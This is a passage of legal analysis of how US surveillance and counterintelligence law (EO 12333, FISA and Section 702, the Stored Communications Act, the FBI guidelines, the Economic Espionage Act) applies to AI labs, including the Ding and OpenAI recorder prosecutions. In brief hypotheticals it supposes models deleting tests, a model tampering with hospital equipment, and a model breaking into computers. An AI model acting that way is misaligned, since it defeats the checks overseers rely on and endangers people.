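An agency may also test a model that it is considering buying. Section 1.4(e) allows research, development and procurement related to an agency's functions, and section 2.7 lets agencies sign contracts with companies. An agency that wants a model to translate intercepted messages can reasonably check whether it invents passages or ignores instructions. The agency might learn quite a lot about misalignment from these tests, but it could influence the developer's response only by refusing to buy the model. If the testing involved experiments on people, such as asking volunteers to attempt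 a dangerous task with a model's help, section 2.10 would require the agency to follow federal guidelines on research subjects and to document their informed consent as those guidelines require.

Section 2.7 gives academic research groups a protection that commercial labs doing the same work lack. An agency can hide its sponsorship of a contract from a company, but it needs the consent of appropriate university officials to contract with a university.

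### Joining a lab without disclosure

Section 2.9 restricts undisclosed participation in American organizations. Besides following the Attorney General procedures, the head of the agency, or someone the head designates, must decide that the participation is essential to a lawful purpose. The order also forbids undisclosed participation "for the purpose of influencing the activity of the organization or its members", except by the FBI in a lawful investigation, or when the organization is made up mainly of foreigners and the agency reasonably believes it is acting for a foreign power.

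An American lab will almost never fit the description of a foreign power's organization. The NSA and CIA therefore cannot secretly place an engineer in a lab to steer its decisions, even to make its models safer. The FBI could do so in a lawful investigation. An adviser from any of the three agencies would not break this rule if the lab's management knew about the affiliation, because section 2.9 covers only undisclosed participation.

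The CIA's overview of its procedures describes undisclosed participation as limited to certain situations, which is a fair summary, though those situations are quite varied. Officers need no special approval to attend a conference open to everyone or register on a public website, provided the organizers don't require them to state their affiliation. With approval from the agency's deputy director, officers may ask someone who already works at an American organization to help with authorized intelligence work, without telling the organization. The approval can last three years and cover several officers, each of whom also needs individual approval. An officer who wants to join an organization in a way the other categories don't cover needs the approval of the CIA's director and the agreement of its general counsel, case by case.

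A lab might therefore have an employee who secretly helps the CIA. The clearest lawful example would be a researcher who meets scientists from a foreign military laboratory at conferences and tells the CIA what they are working on. The CIA could not use the same researcher to learn about the lab's own domestic activities and call that foreign intelligence.

An officer who joins undercover faces further limits. Without additional approval, the officer may collect only public or volunteered information about US persons. A colleague's answer to the officer's question over lunch counts as volunteered, but a document the colleague finds at the officer's request does not.

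The table shows how the order applies to a lab incorporated in Delaware, with its staff and computers in the United States. It leaves out ordinary criminal investigations, which section 2.2 excludes from the order.

| Act | FBI | NSA | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the lab's public papers | Yes, for an authorized purpose: 1.7(g), 2.3(a) | Yes, for its signals intelligence or security work: 1.7(c), 2.3(a) | Yes, for foreign intelligence or counterintelligence: 1.7(a), 2.3(a) |
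| Interview a willing researcher | Yes: 1.7(g), 2.3(a) and (b) | Yes, openly and for its own missions: 1.7(c), 2.3(a) and (b) | Yes, but not to gather foreign intelligence about the lab's domestic activities: 1.7(a), 2.3(a) and (b) |
| Test a model by agreement | Yes, for counterintelligence or to help another agency: 1.7(g), 2.6(c) | Yes, to protect national security systems, to buy the model or to help another agency: 1.4(e), 1.7(c)(6), 2.6(c) | Yes, to buy the model or to help another agency: 1.4(e), 2.6(c) |
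| Place an undisclosed employee | Yes, under its procedures, and it may influence the lab during a lawful investigation: 2.9(a) | Only if essential and under its procedures, and never to influence the lab: 2.9 | Only if essential and with high-level approval, and never to influence the lab: 2.9 |
| Intercept internal messages without consent | Only against a foreign power or its agent, and as FISA allows: 2.4, 2.5 | Only against a foreign power or its agent, and as FISA allows: 2.4, 2.5 | No: 2.4(a) |

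The last row changes if one party to a message consents, because the definition of electronic surveillance in section 3.5(c) excludes messages acquired with a party's consent. An employee can therefore let an agency read messages exchanged with a colleague. It is less clear whether a lab is a party to a customer's conversation with its model, because the company runs the system that writes the replies but its employees might never see them.

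### Whether a model contains information about people

Most of these rules take effect when an agency collects information, but the order doesn't define collection. For the CIA, it means receiving information for official purposes, whether or not the agency keeps it. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that other agencies' procedures generally take a similar approach. They exclude data that only passes through a system, or that someone views without saving or using it. On that reading, an NSA tester who glances at a lab's records on the lab's own screen may have collected nothing, but one who uses those records to write a report has collected information, even without taking a copy.

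It is harder to say what an agency receives when it obtains a model. During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. That text may include news stories, forum posts and other material about millions of Americans. If receiving the weights counted as receiving the text, any agency that bought a commercial model would have a huge amount of information about US persons.

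The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance that applies the existing order and procedures to AI models without replacing them. AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) dates the guidance to October 24, 2024, and it became public in November. *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community* explains that an agency "acquires" a model when it hosts or accesses it in a way the public cannot. An agency therefore acquires a model by installing it on a classified network, but not by using it through an ordinary chatbot account.

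Acquiring a model does not by itself amount to collecting its training data. Whether an agency has collected the data depends on the facts, especially whether it can recover the data in its original form, directly or by reverse-engineering the model. It also depends on whether the agency has the authority and the intention to do so. When a company delivers a finished model and keeps the training data, as is usual, the agency has not collected that data.

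Testing an unreleased model could be less straightforward. A tester may try to extract private details from the model's training data to see whether the model will repeat them, which is much closer to collection than asking it to attack a practice network. A lab could also give testers the training data itself, in which case the agency would have received the data without extracting it. An agreement between a lab and an agency should probably cover both situations in advance.

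The guidance is much stricter when an agency changes a model using protected information it has already collected, for example by fine-tuning the model (training it further, which alters its weights) or connecting it to a database that it searches while answering. The agency must follow its Attorney General procedures, including any applicable rules on using, searching, keeping and sharing the information. Before starting, it must consult its general counsel and its chief AI officer, among others. If the information came from FISA surveillance, the agency must also coordinate with the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If an agency has fine-tuned a model on data collected under the order, the rules for searching that data also apply to the prompts people type into the model.

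Feldman accepts the approach to acquisition but argues that the rules on changing a model do not fit model weights. The Defense manual generally lets agencies keep unreviewed information about US persons for up to five years. An agency can then delete a file from a database, but it cannot reliably remove that file's influence from billions of weights without retraining the model, and it might have to discard the model entirely. The sharing rules cause a similar problem, because an agency can send a colleague part of a file but not part of a model. On searches, Feldman argues that a model responds to a prompt by generating a new answer from patterns it has learned, rather than retrieving a stored record.

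The argument about deletion is the strongest of these. The argument about searches is weaker because, as Feldman acknowledges, models sometimes memorize passages and repeat them word for word. A prompt can then produce much the same result as a database search. Feldman replies that agencies can reduce the risk by adding noise during training, filtering answers, testing for leaks and keeping logs, although none of these methods is perfect.

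Feldman also predicts that cautious agency lawyers will stop their agencies from training models on their own data, and that agencies will depend on commercial models they cannot properly inspect. Feldman bases this on the wording of the guidance and doesn't identify an agency that gave up a project because of it. Feldman cites Scale AI's Defense Llama as a fine-tuned model already in use on classified networks, but this example doesn't show whether the prediction is right. Its developers trained it on military doctrine, international law and intelligence guides, which are unlikely to contain much protected information about Americans.

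Feldman proposes exempting models shown not to reveal protected information, and rewriting the procedures to distinguish storing a document from learning from it. A Just Security article, mainly about models that search communications the agencies already hold, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the rules. Such a model could identify an American whose name an agency had removed from a report, without anyone filing the usual request. It could also find a person by the meaning of their messages, without an analyst typing the name that would normally appear in the search log. The article recommends that Congress require agencies to show that their limits still work when they use these models.

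The two arguments are compatible because rules written for separate files can be too strict for a model trained on the files and too weak for one that searches them. Feldman's exemption would need to cover both risks, because a model that never reveals its own training data could still identify people in someone else's data. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence committed to reviewing the guidance every six months, but according to Feldman it has not publicly issued a revision.

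## FISA and a lab's communications, 1978 to 2026

Under Executive Order 12333, the Attorney General must approve an intelligence agency's most intrusive methods case by case. Inside the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) usually requires a judge's approval as well. Congress passed FISA in 1978, partly to deal with the foreign cases that the Keith decision had left open. In 2008 it added Section 702, which covers the communications of foreigners abroad. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection under it continues for now.

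### Orders against a single target

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes how the government applies for an individual surveillance order. A federal officer, with the Attorney General's approval, submits an application to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court). The application must identify or describe the target and include a sworn statement of the facts. It must also specify what information the government wants, how long the surveillance will last and how the agency will limit what it collects about US persons.

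The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears only the government's side. To issue an order, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target is using, or about to use, the accounts or places the government wants to monitor. An order against a US person lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days.

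FISA recognizes seven kinds of foreign power, according to the text on the federal site govinfo. They include foreign governments, terrorist groups and any organization that a foreign government directs and controls, but not an ordinary private company abroad. If a privately owned Chinese AI company paid an American engineer in California to steal a lab's model weights, the FBI would need evidence tying the theft to the Chinese state or another foreign power to get a FISA order against the engineer. Without that evidence, it would need an ordinary criminal warrant.

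Under FISA, an engineer can be an agent of a foreign power without stealing anything. The term also covers people who knowingly carry out other secret intelligence activities on a foreign intelligence service's orders, if those activities break American criminal law. Planting a hidden flaw in a model might qualify. Sabotage for a foreign power qualifies too, but FISA defines sabotage by reference to criminal statutes that mainly protect national defense property, so tampering with a consumer chatbot might not count. A judge can't find that an American is an agent of a foreign power solely because of activities the First Amendment protects, such as writing articles that praise China's AI policy.

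FISA's definition of a "person" includes corporations, so in principle a lab could be an agent of a foreign power. The company would have to be knowingly spying for that power, which in practice means that the people running it would have to be doing so. One employee's spying does not make the company a foreign agent. Nothing in the definition suggests that an AI model is a person, so the government could not get an order against a misbehaving model by claiming that the model was a foreign agent.

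An order can reach a lab's systems even when the lab is not the target. If the engineer used a work account, the court could let the FBI monitor that account and could order the lab to help in secret. Under an individual order, the court can require help from landlords, custodians and any other person it specifies, so it doesn't matter whether a lab counts as a communications company. The lab's head of security might know about the surveillance while the engineer's manager did not. The FBI would also see some colleagues' messages, and court-approved procedures would limit what it could keep.

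The Attorney General can authorize some surveillance for up to a year without a court order, but this power would not cover an American lab's systems. It covers only communication channels that foreign powers alone use, and technical signals from property that they openly and exclusively control. There must also be no substantial likelihood of acquiring US persons' communications.

### How Section 702 collection works

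Under Section 702, the court approves a surveillance program and the agencies choose the targets. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification with written procedures for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and searching the results. The court checks these procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and can approve collection for up to a year. It sometimes refuses. According to ODNI, the court rejected a new certification on drug trafficking in February 2025, then approved one in April.

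The government then sends companies directives that oblige them to help. Analysts pick targets by details such as an email address or telephone number, without returning to the court each time. A target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, and the purpose must be to obtain foreign intelligence, but the target need not work for a foreign power. A manager at the private Chinese company could therefore be a Section 702 target even if the FBI had no grounds for a FISA order against the engineer in California. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to official figures in anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

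Agencies may not use Section 702 to target a US person anywhere, or anyone they know to be in the United States. An engineer on a temporary visa is not a US person but still may not be targeted while in San Francisco. The statute also bans reverse targeting, in which an agency targets a foreigner abroad in order to read the messages of a particular person in the United States. For example, the NSA may not target a former student in London in order to read the messages of a lab's chief scientist in the United States.

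Agencies still collect the messages Americans send to a target. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, explains that agencies obtain information about a US person only if a target is talking to, or about, that person. An American AI lab is also a US person, and if it has customers all over the world, targets probably mention it fairly often, for example when two foreign officials discuss how to get access to its newest model.

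The FBI and other agencies can search the collected communications for a particular American's messages. FBI staff need approval from a supervisor or a lawyer, but not a warrant. These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Critics want Congress to require a court's permission. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that agents should need a warrant or an individual FISA order before reading an American's messages.

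*Section 702*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the government doesn't need a warrant to read information it already lawfully holds. It compares searching this information to the FBI getting a suspect's tax return from the tax authorities, and notes that the FISA court has held four times that such searches are not separate events under the Fourth Amendment. The comparison is rather weak, because taxpayers know they are sending their returns to the government, while an engineer writing to a friend in Taipei does not know that an agency is collecting the friend's email. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, released in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn disagreed with the FISA court and held that the government had needed a warrant to search for an American resident's messages.

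### Whether a lab must assist

The government can send a Section 702 directive only to an "electronic communication service provider". The definition is in the U.S. Code subchapter that govinfo's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States* reproduces. Until 2024, it had four main categories:

- telecommunications carriers;
- services that let users send or receive electronic communications;
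- remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing over a network;
- other communication service providers with access to messages as they travel or while they are in storage.

The definition also covered these companies' officers, employees and agents.

In litigation that began in 2022, one company persuaded the FISA court that it was none of these. The published rulings do not disclose what kind of company it was, but The New York Times identified it as a data center for cloud computing, according to the Brennan Center. The law firm ZwillGen concluded that the courts had excluded businesses with access to the equipment that carries or stores messages but no direct access to the messages themselves.

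The government then asked Congress for a wider definition. ZwillGen pointed out that an early draft would have reached business landlords, shared offices and hotels. The version that became law in April 2024 covers any other "service provider" with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It exempts places that serve mainly as homes, hotels, community facilities or food service establishments, and none of these exemptions fits an AI lab.

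Supporters said the change was small. The Office of the Attorney General (2024) told Senate leaders it was a technical amendment, and the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) also calls it a "technical modification". The Record reported that the Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of provider in the 2022 litigation.

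Opponents pointed out that almost every business provides some service and has a router. The Brennan Center warned that a small firm that couldn't separate a target's messages from everyone else's might have to give NSA staff direct access to its equipment. It also argued that the drafters had deliberately used broad wording to hide which kind of company had won in court. Goitein (2026), who works on national security law at the center, told Congress that the government could now compel a "dizzying range" of organizations.

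The opponents have the better reading of the text. The Justice Department may well have kept its promise, but the promise is not in the statute, and a later Attorney General could drop it. Lawmakers have since proposed narrowing the definition. One 2026 Senate bill (available on govinfo) would repeal the expansion while extending Section 702 for four years.

FISA's 2024 wording seems to cover data centers. If a lab runs its models on rented computers, the government could therefore send a directive to the data center's owner without involving the lab. But if the lab encrypted its users' conversations and kept the keys, the owner might have nothing readable to provide.

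Chatbot services are harder to classify, and no public ruling appears to address them. The main argument for covering them is that a chatbot processes text for the public over a network, which is very close to the definition of a remote computing service. Many chatbots also let users share conversations or work in groups, so they carry messages between people. If both arguments failed, the government could turn to the 2024 category, since any lab that runs a chatbot has access to equipment that stores communications.

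The argument against treating a lab as a communications provider is that a chatbot user is asking a company's computer for an answer, not sending a message to another person. Courts have been reluctant to treat every business with a website as a provider. In 2005, a federal court in New York held that letting passengers book flights on its site did not make JetBlue one. But chatbot customers are paying for the processing itself, whereas JetBlue's were paying for travel. A lab with a public chatbot therefore probably falls within at least one of the categories. The Justice Department's promise would help the lab only if none of the older categories covered it.

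If a lab has to assist under Section 702, a directive could require it to provide a foreign target's conversations with its chatbot. The directive would not give an agency general access to the lab or entitle the NSA to test an unreleased model or copy its weights, because those are not a foreign target's communications.

### What a lab may hand over voluntarily

Sharing users' conversations with the government is legally different from letting it test a lab's own model. Unless an exception applies, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' stored messages, or from giving government bodies customers' account records, such as names and login times. The Congressional Research Service notes that customers can sue a provider that breaks these rules.

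One exception applies when the sender or recipient consents. For a remote computing service, the subscriber can consent, so a business might be able to agree on behalf of staff who use its company account. Another exception lets a lab disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. If thousands of accounts were distilling its model, that exception would probably cover some of the conversations that revealed the scheme, though not those of unrelated customers.

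Another exception covers emergencies. If the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury, it can give a government body the messages that the emergency requires it to disclose. A lab could use this if a user seemed to be planning a shooting, or if a model acting for a user was interfering with hospital equipment. The company can also pass on messages it came across by accident that appear to concern a crime, but only to a law enforcement agency, which would include the FBI but not the CIA.

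None of these exceptions lets a lab hand over a month of users' conversations so that government testers can look for misalignment. Removing the users' names might not help, because the ban applies to what the messages contain. The lab could instead provide its own staff's test conversations with the model. It could also report how often the model had deleted tests, without revealing any customer's messages.

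The table shows this act's rules, assuming the act covers the lab's chatbot. Other laws, contracts and the agencies' own procedures may restrict sharing further.

| Material | May the lab give it to a government agency voluntarily? |
|---|---|
| Access to an unreleased model, or its weights | Yes |
| Results of the lab's own tests | Yes, if they do not reveal customers' messages |
| Employees' messages on an internal system | Generally yes, because the lab does not offer that system to the public |
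| Customers' account records | Only under an exception |
| Customers' conversations | Only under an exception |

The 1986 act and Section 702 use the same definitions of a communication service and a remote computing service, so whether each covers a chatbot is partly the same question. A lab that tells the FISA court it is neither kind of service might escape a directive, but it would also be arguing that the 1986 act does not protect its users. The 2024 expansion widened the gap between the two laws by letting the government compel a company to assist because of the equipment it has, even if the 1986 act does not stop that company from disclosing messages voluntarily.

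The ban on disclosure by remote computing services applies only when the provider lacks permission to look at the contents for any purpose beyond storage or processing. A lab whose terms let it train new models on users' conversations could argue that it has this permission. It could also argue that, as the recipient of every prompt, it can consent to disclosure itself. Courts have not settled how these arguments apply to chatbots, so a lab that relied on them would put its users' privacy at considerable risk.

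A privacy policy that satisfied the CIA's rule on consent might not solve the problem either, because the lab would still have to show that its users had lawfully consented under the 1986 act.

### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. The last full renewal, in April 2024, ran until April 20, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. Congress then resorted to short extensions. On April 30 the House voted 261 to 111 for a six-week extension, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported. Before that extension ran out, President Trump picked Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats turned against renewal, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).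 All of FISA's Title VII, including Section 702 and the provider definition, expired on June 12.

Collection continued because FISA's transition rules keep existing orders, authorizations and directives in force until they expire. In March, the FISA court had approved another year of surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) cites three people familiar with the process who said the approval lasts until March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the date as March 17.

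Companies that already have directives must still obey them and remain protected from lawsuits for doing so. Refusing could cost $250,000 a day, according to WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*. A company could challenge its directive in the FISA court, but in 2008 the court held that it could still enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

A lab that had received no directive before June 12 might have a better argument. The transition rules expressly preserve existing directives, and the lab could argue that the government cannot issue new ones. The government would presumably reply that the rules also preserve the yearly authorization, including the power to issue directives under it.

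Once the court's approval expires, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. It could then no longer target many foreigners it can lawfully target today, including the manager at the private Chinese company, unless it could show a tie to a foreign power. Anticipating this, the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio on June 6 to have the agencies look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could not override what remains of FISA or the Stored Communications Act.

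### The secret ruling and the attempt at renewal

The government has not published the ruling that came with the March approval. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Wyden's office, reproduces a letter in which the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee confirmed that the court had issued a classified opinion on March 17. Wyden (2026), a Democrat on that committee and a longtime critic of the program, told colleagues in June that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The details are in a separate classified letter.

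Press reports give a partial account. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the judge objected to filtering tools that the FBI, NSA and other agencies use to sift raw data. VPNLab's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026) cites an October WIRED report that these tools let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. The court reportedly held that using such a filter to find an American's messages counts as a search for that American. If so, the official counts of searches are probably too low, and an analyst who filtered a foreign target's mail to show only messages from a lab's staff would need the same approvals as one who typed in their names.

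Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the legal deadline for declassifying the opinion passed in mid-September. On November 24 the privacy group EPIC sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to obtain the opinion. Until the government publishes it, most Americans, and any lab deciding whether to challenge a directive, must rely on leaks and hints.

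Supporters of Section 702 want to restore it before the new Congress, with its Democratic majorities, meets in January. They include Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach an extension to the annual defense bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. Wyden opposes any renewal without major reforms, and more than 25 civil society groups have objected to adding an extension so late. As of November 18, negotiators had not agreed on whether to include it in the defense bill.

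The wording of any extension matters to the labs, as does the date. An extension that revived the old text would restore the 2024 provider definition. One of the Senate's reform bills, S. 3893, would instead narrow that definition and require a warrant to search for Americans' messages.

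## The FBI and the protection of labs from spies, 1996 to 2026

Most FBI work to protect labs from spies doesn't involve FISA. Agents usually start by talking to people and checking records, under rules set by the Attorney General. The first such rules were issued in 1976, after the exposure of COINTELPRO. In 2008, the US Department of Justice merged the FBI's separate rules for criminal and national security cases into *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*.

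The guidelines rely on Executive Order 12333 and several statutes to give the FBI the lead role in countering foreign espionage inside the country. Agents don't have to label a case as criminal or as counterintelligence. If a lab reports that an employee has copied its model weights to a private drive, agents can start work before they know whether there is a buyer, or whether that buyer is a foreign government or an American competitor.

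A lab could not sue the FBI just for breaking the guidelines, because they are internal rules that give outsiders no rights. The FBI's director and a few other senior officials can approve departures from the guidelines, but must notify the Justice Department in writing. The FBI must still follow the Constitution and statutes.

The 2008 guidelines still appear to be in force. The FBI applies them through a longer manual, the Domestic Investigations and Operations Guide. Attorneys General also set priorities by memo, as Pam Bondi did for domestic terrorism in December 2025. A former Justice Department lawyer wrote in Lawfare that the guidelines and the manual were among the "rails" that kept investigators from treating belief itself as the problem. The lawyer left the department after losing confidence that this limit still held.

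### What counts as a threat to the national security

The guidelines define a "threat to the national security" as any of four things:

- international terrorism;
- espionage and other intelligence activities, sabotage and assassination, by or for foreign powers, organizations or persons;
- foreign computer intrusion;
- other matters that the Attorney General determines, consistent with Executive Order 12333 or a later order.

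The term "foreign computer intrusion" includes scanning or probing an American computer on behalf of a foreign power, so the FBI can investigate before a break-in succeeds. If a criminal gang without state backing probed a lab's servers, the FBI could still investigate the probe as an ordinary computer crime.

The espionage clause is wider than FISA because it covers spying for foreign organizations and persons as well as foreign powers. The FBI could therefore treat a theft of model weights for a private Chinese company as a national security matter, even if it could not get a FISA order.

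The last clause lets the Attorney General add to the list without going to Congress. The guidelines don't say how the Attorney General must decide or whether the decision has to be public. It is unclear how much the clause could cover, for example whether it could include break-ins by a model that no foreign power controls. Adding a matter would let the FBI investigate it as a national security threat, but would not create a new crime or make a warrant easier to get.

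### Three stages of investigation

An assessment needs an authorized purpose but no particular evidence. Agents could open one to find out which labs foreign spies are likely to target and where those labs are vulnerable. They can interview staff, read public material, check government records and follow someone in public. They can compel disclosure only with a grand jury subpoena for the subscriber details of a telephone or email account.

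Agents can also recruit informants during an assessment, so they could ask a lab employee to become a source before they suspect anyone at the company. If the source then reported on the lab without its knowledge, the FBI might also have to follow its policy on undisclosed participation in organizations.

Agents can open a preliminary investigation with a supervisor's approval if they have information or an allegation that a crime or a national security threat may exist, or that someone may be a target of one. They can then use undercover operations, lie detector tests and national security letters. They can also obtain stored email through the legal process that the Stored Communications Act requires. They still cannot tap a telephone without the consent of someone on the call, or carry out a search that requires a warrant.

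Agents can open a full investigation only if they can state facts that reasonably indicate a crime or threat, or a possible target. They may then use any lawful method, but opening the investigation does not authorize a search. A judge will normally issue a search warrant only on probable cause, which is a higher standard.

| Stage | Basis | Time limit | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorized purpose | None in the guidelines | Interviews, informants, public and government records, physical surveillance that needs no court order |
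| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation | Six months; headquarters must approve any extension beyond a year | All lawful methods except wiretaps, searches that need a warrant, and Section 702 collection |
| Full investigation | Facts that reasonably indicate a crime, a threat or a target | None | All lawful methods |

If agents visited a lab in Seattle to ask whether foreign recruiters had approached its staff, that would be an assessment. If an employee told them that a colleague secretly worked for a Chinese state-owned company, they could open a preliminary investigation. Access logs showing that the colleague had downloaded model weights the night before flying to Shenzhen would probably justify a full investigation.

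The FBI can also open an investigation because a lab is a possible victim, so a file that names a company does not mean agents suspect it. If the subject of a full national security investigation is a US person, the FBI must notify the Justice Department's National Security Division within 30 days.

The rules are different when agents only want foreign intelligence. They can ask for it during an assessment, but any further investigation for that purpose alone must be a full one, approved by the head of a field office or by headquarters. Agents must also deal with US persons openly and with their consent as far as practicable. So an agent who wants to know what a lab's researchers have heard about a competitor in Beijing should normally ask them openly.

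### National security letters

A national security letter is a written demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. The guidelines list five statutory provisions that authorize these letters. The provisions cover communications, financial and credit records, and some records about people with access to classified information.

The provision most relevant to labs is 18 U.S.C. 2709, which applies to communication providers. A senior FBI official must certify that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation of international terrorism or secret intelligence activities. The FBI can then send a letter demanding a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the contents of messages. It can also forbid the company to reveal the letter if disclosure might cause certain harms, such as endangering someone or interfering with an investigation.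 The company can challenge both the demand and the secrecy requirement in court.

It is unclear whether the FBI could use a national security letter to identify the holder of a chatbot account. Section 2709 names electronic communication services but not remote computing services, and a chatbot fits the second description better. A lab might therefore reasonably object, though the FBI could still send letters to a suspect's telephone company and bank. No such letter would let the FBI demand a lab's model weights or training logs.

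### The Economic Espionage Act

Prosecutors had no general federal statute against stealing trade secrets until the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offenses. Both apply to information that is valuable because other people do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A lab's unreleased model weights would normally qualify, but weights it has published would not.

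Section 1831 covers economic espionage. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or one of its agents. Section 1832 covers ordinary trade secret theft. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the offense would harm the owner. Each count carries a maximum prison sentence of 15 years for economic espionage and 10 years for theft.

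The difference between trade secret theft and economic espionage can be very hard to prove. An engineer who takes chip designs to a startup in Shanghai has probably committed trade secret theft. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the engineer thought the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, which prosecutors said he uploaded to a personal Google Cloud account. The material described the hardware and software Google's supercomputing data centers use to train large AI models, and included chip designs. In 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to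 train such models.

Google discovered the copying only after most of it was over. Prosecutors said that in December 2023 Google noticed Ding uploading files while in China, and he said he wanted evidence of his work. Later that month the company learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then checked his earlier network activity and found the other uploads. FBI agents searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him in March.

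The original indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors expanded the case in February 2025, and it went to trial with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Ding argued that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that section 1831 did not require this, according to Courthouse News. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

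In August, Chhabria threw out the seven economic espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place (Reuters, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Prosecutors had some evidence of a Chinese government connection. Business Today (2026) mentions documents about replicating Google's platform for China's needs and Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent program. But Chhabria found no indication that Ding meant to give officials the secrets or that his colleagues in China worked for the government. Chhabria said that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

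The distinction is subtle, since a government usually expects to benefit from what it buys. The timing probably helped Ding, because he had done most of the copying before the months in which the judge saw this intent.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, though Business Today gives the fine as $25,000. The maximum penalties are a poor guide to the punishment someone risks by stealing from a lab.

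Economic espionage cases against companies have also failed. A judge in San Francisco acquitted the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, mid-trial, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) describes. State ownership may make it easier to show a benefit to a foreign government, but prosecutors still have to prove the theft.

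### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge that does not require proof that a trade secret or a foreign government was involved. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on September 30 staff found an encrypted recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, inside a wad of toilet paper in a USB port on the back of a television. The complaint accuses the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, of hiding it.

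OpenAI did much of the early investigation. It used its own models to help trace the device, and its cameras had recorded Alfozan about six times near the room, which he was not authorized to use. The company then installed a camera inside the room, which filmed him checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI and fired him. It said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

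Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint does not allege spying, but prosecutors later said in an October filing that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both, and that more serious charges might follow, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

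The Saudi connection is a suspicion so far, and the Ding ruling gives prosecutors good reason to be careful with it. A job offer from a royal would not prove that Alfozan meant to benefit the Saudi state. In the announcement of the arrest, FBI Director Kash Patel nevertheless called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Under the FBI's guidelines, agents can investigate the recording as a crime and the possible Saudi connection as a national security threat at the same time.

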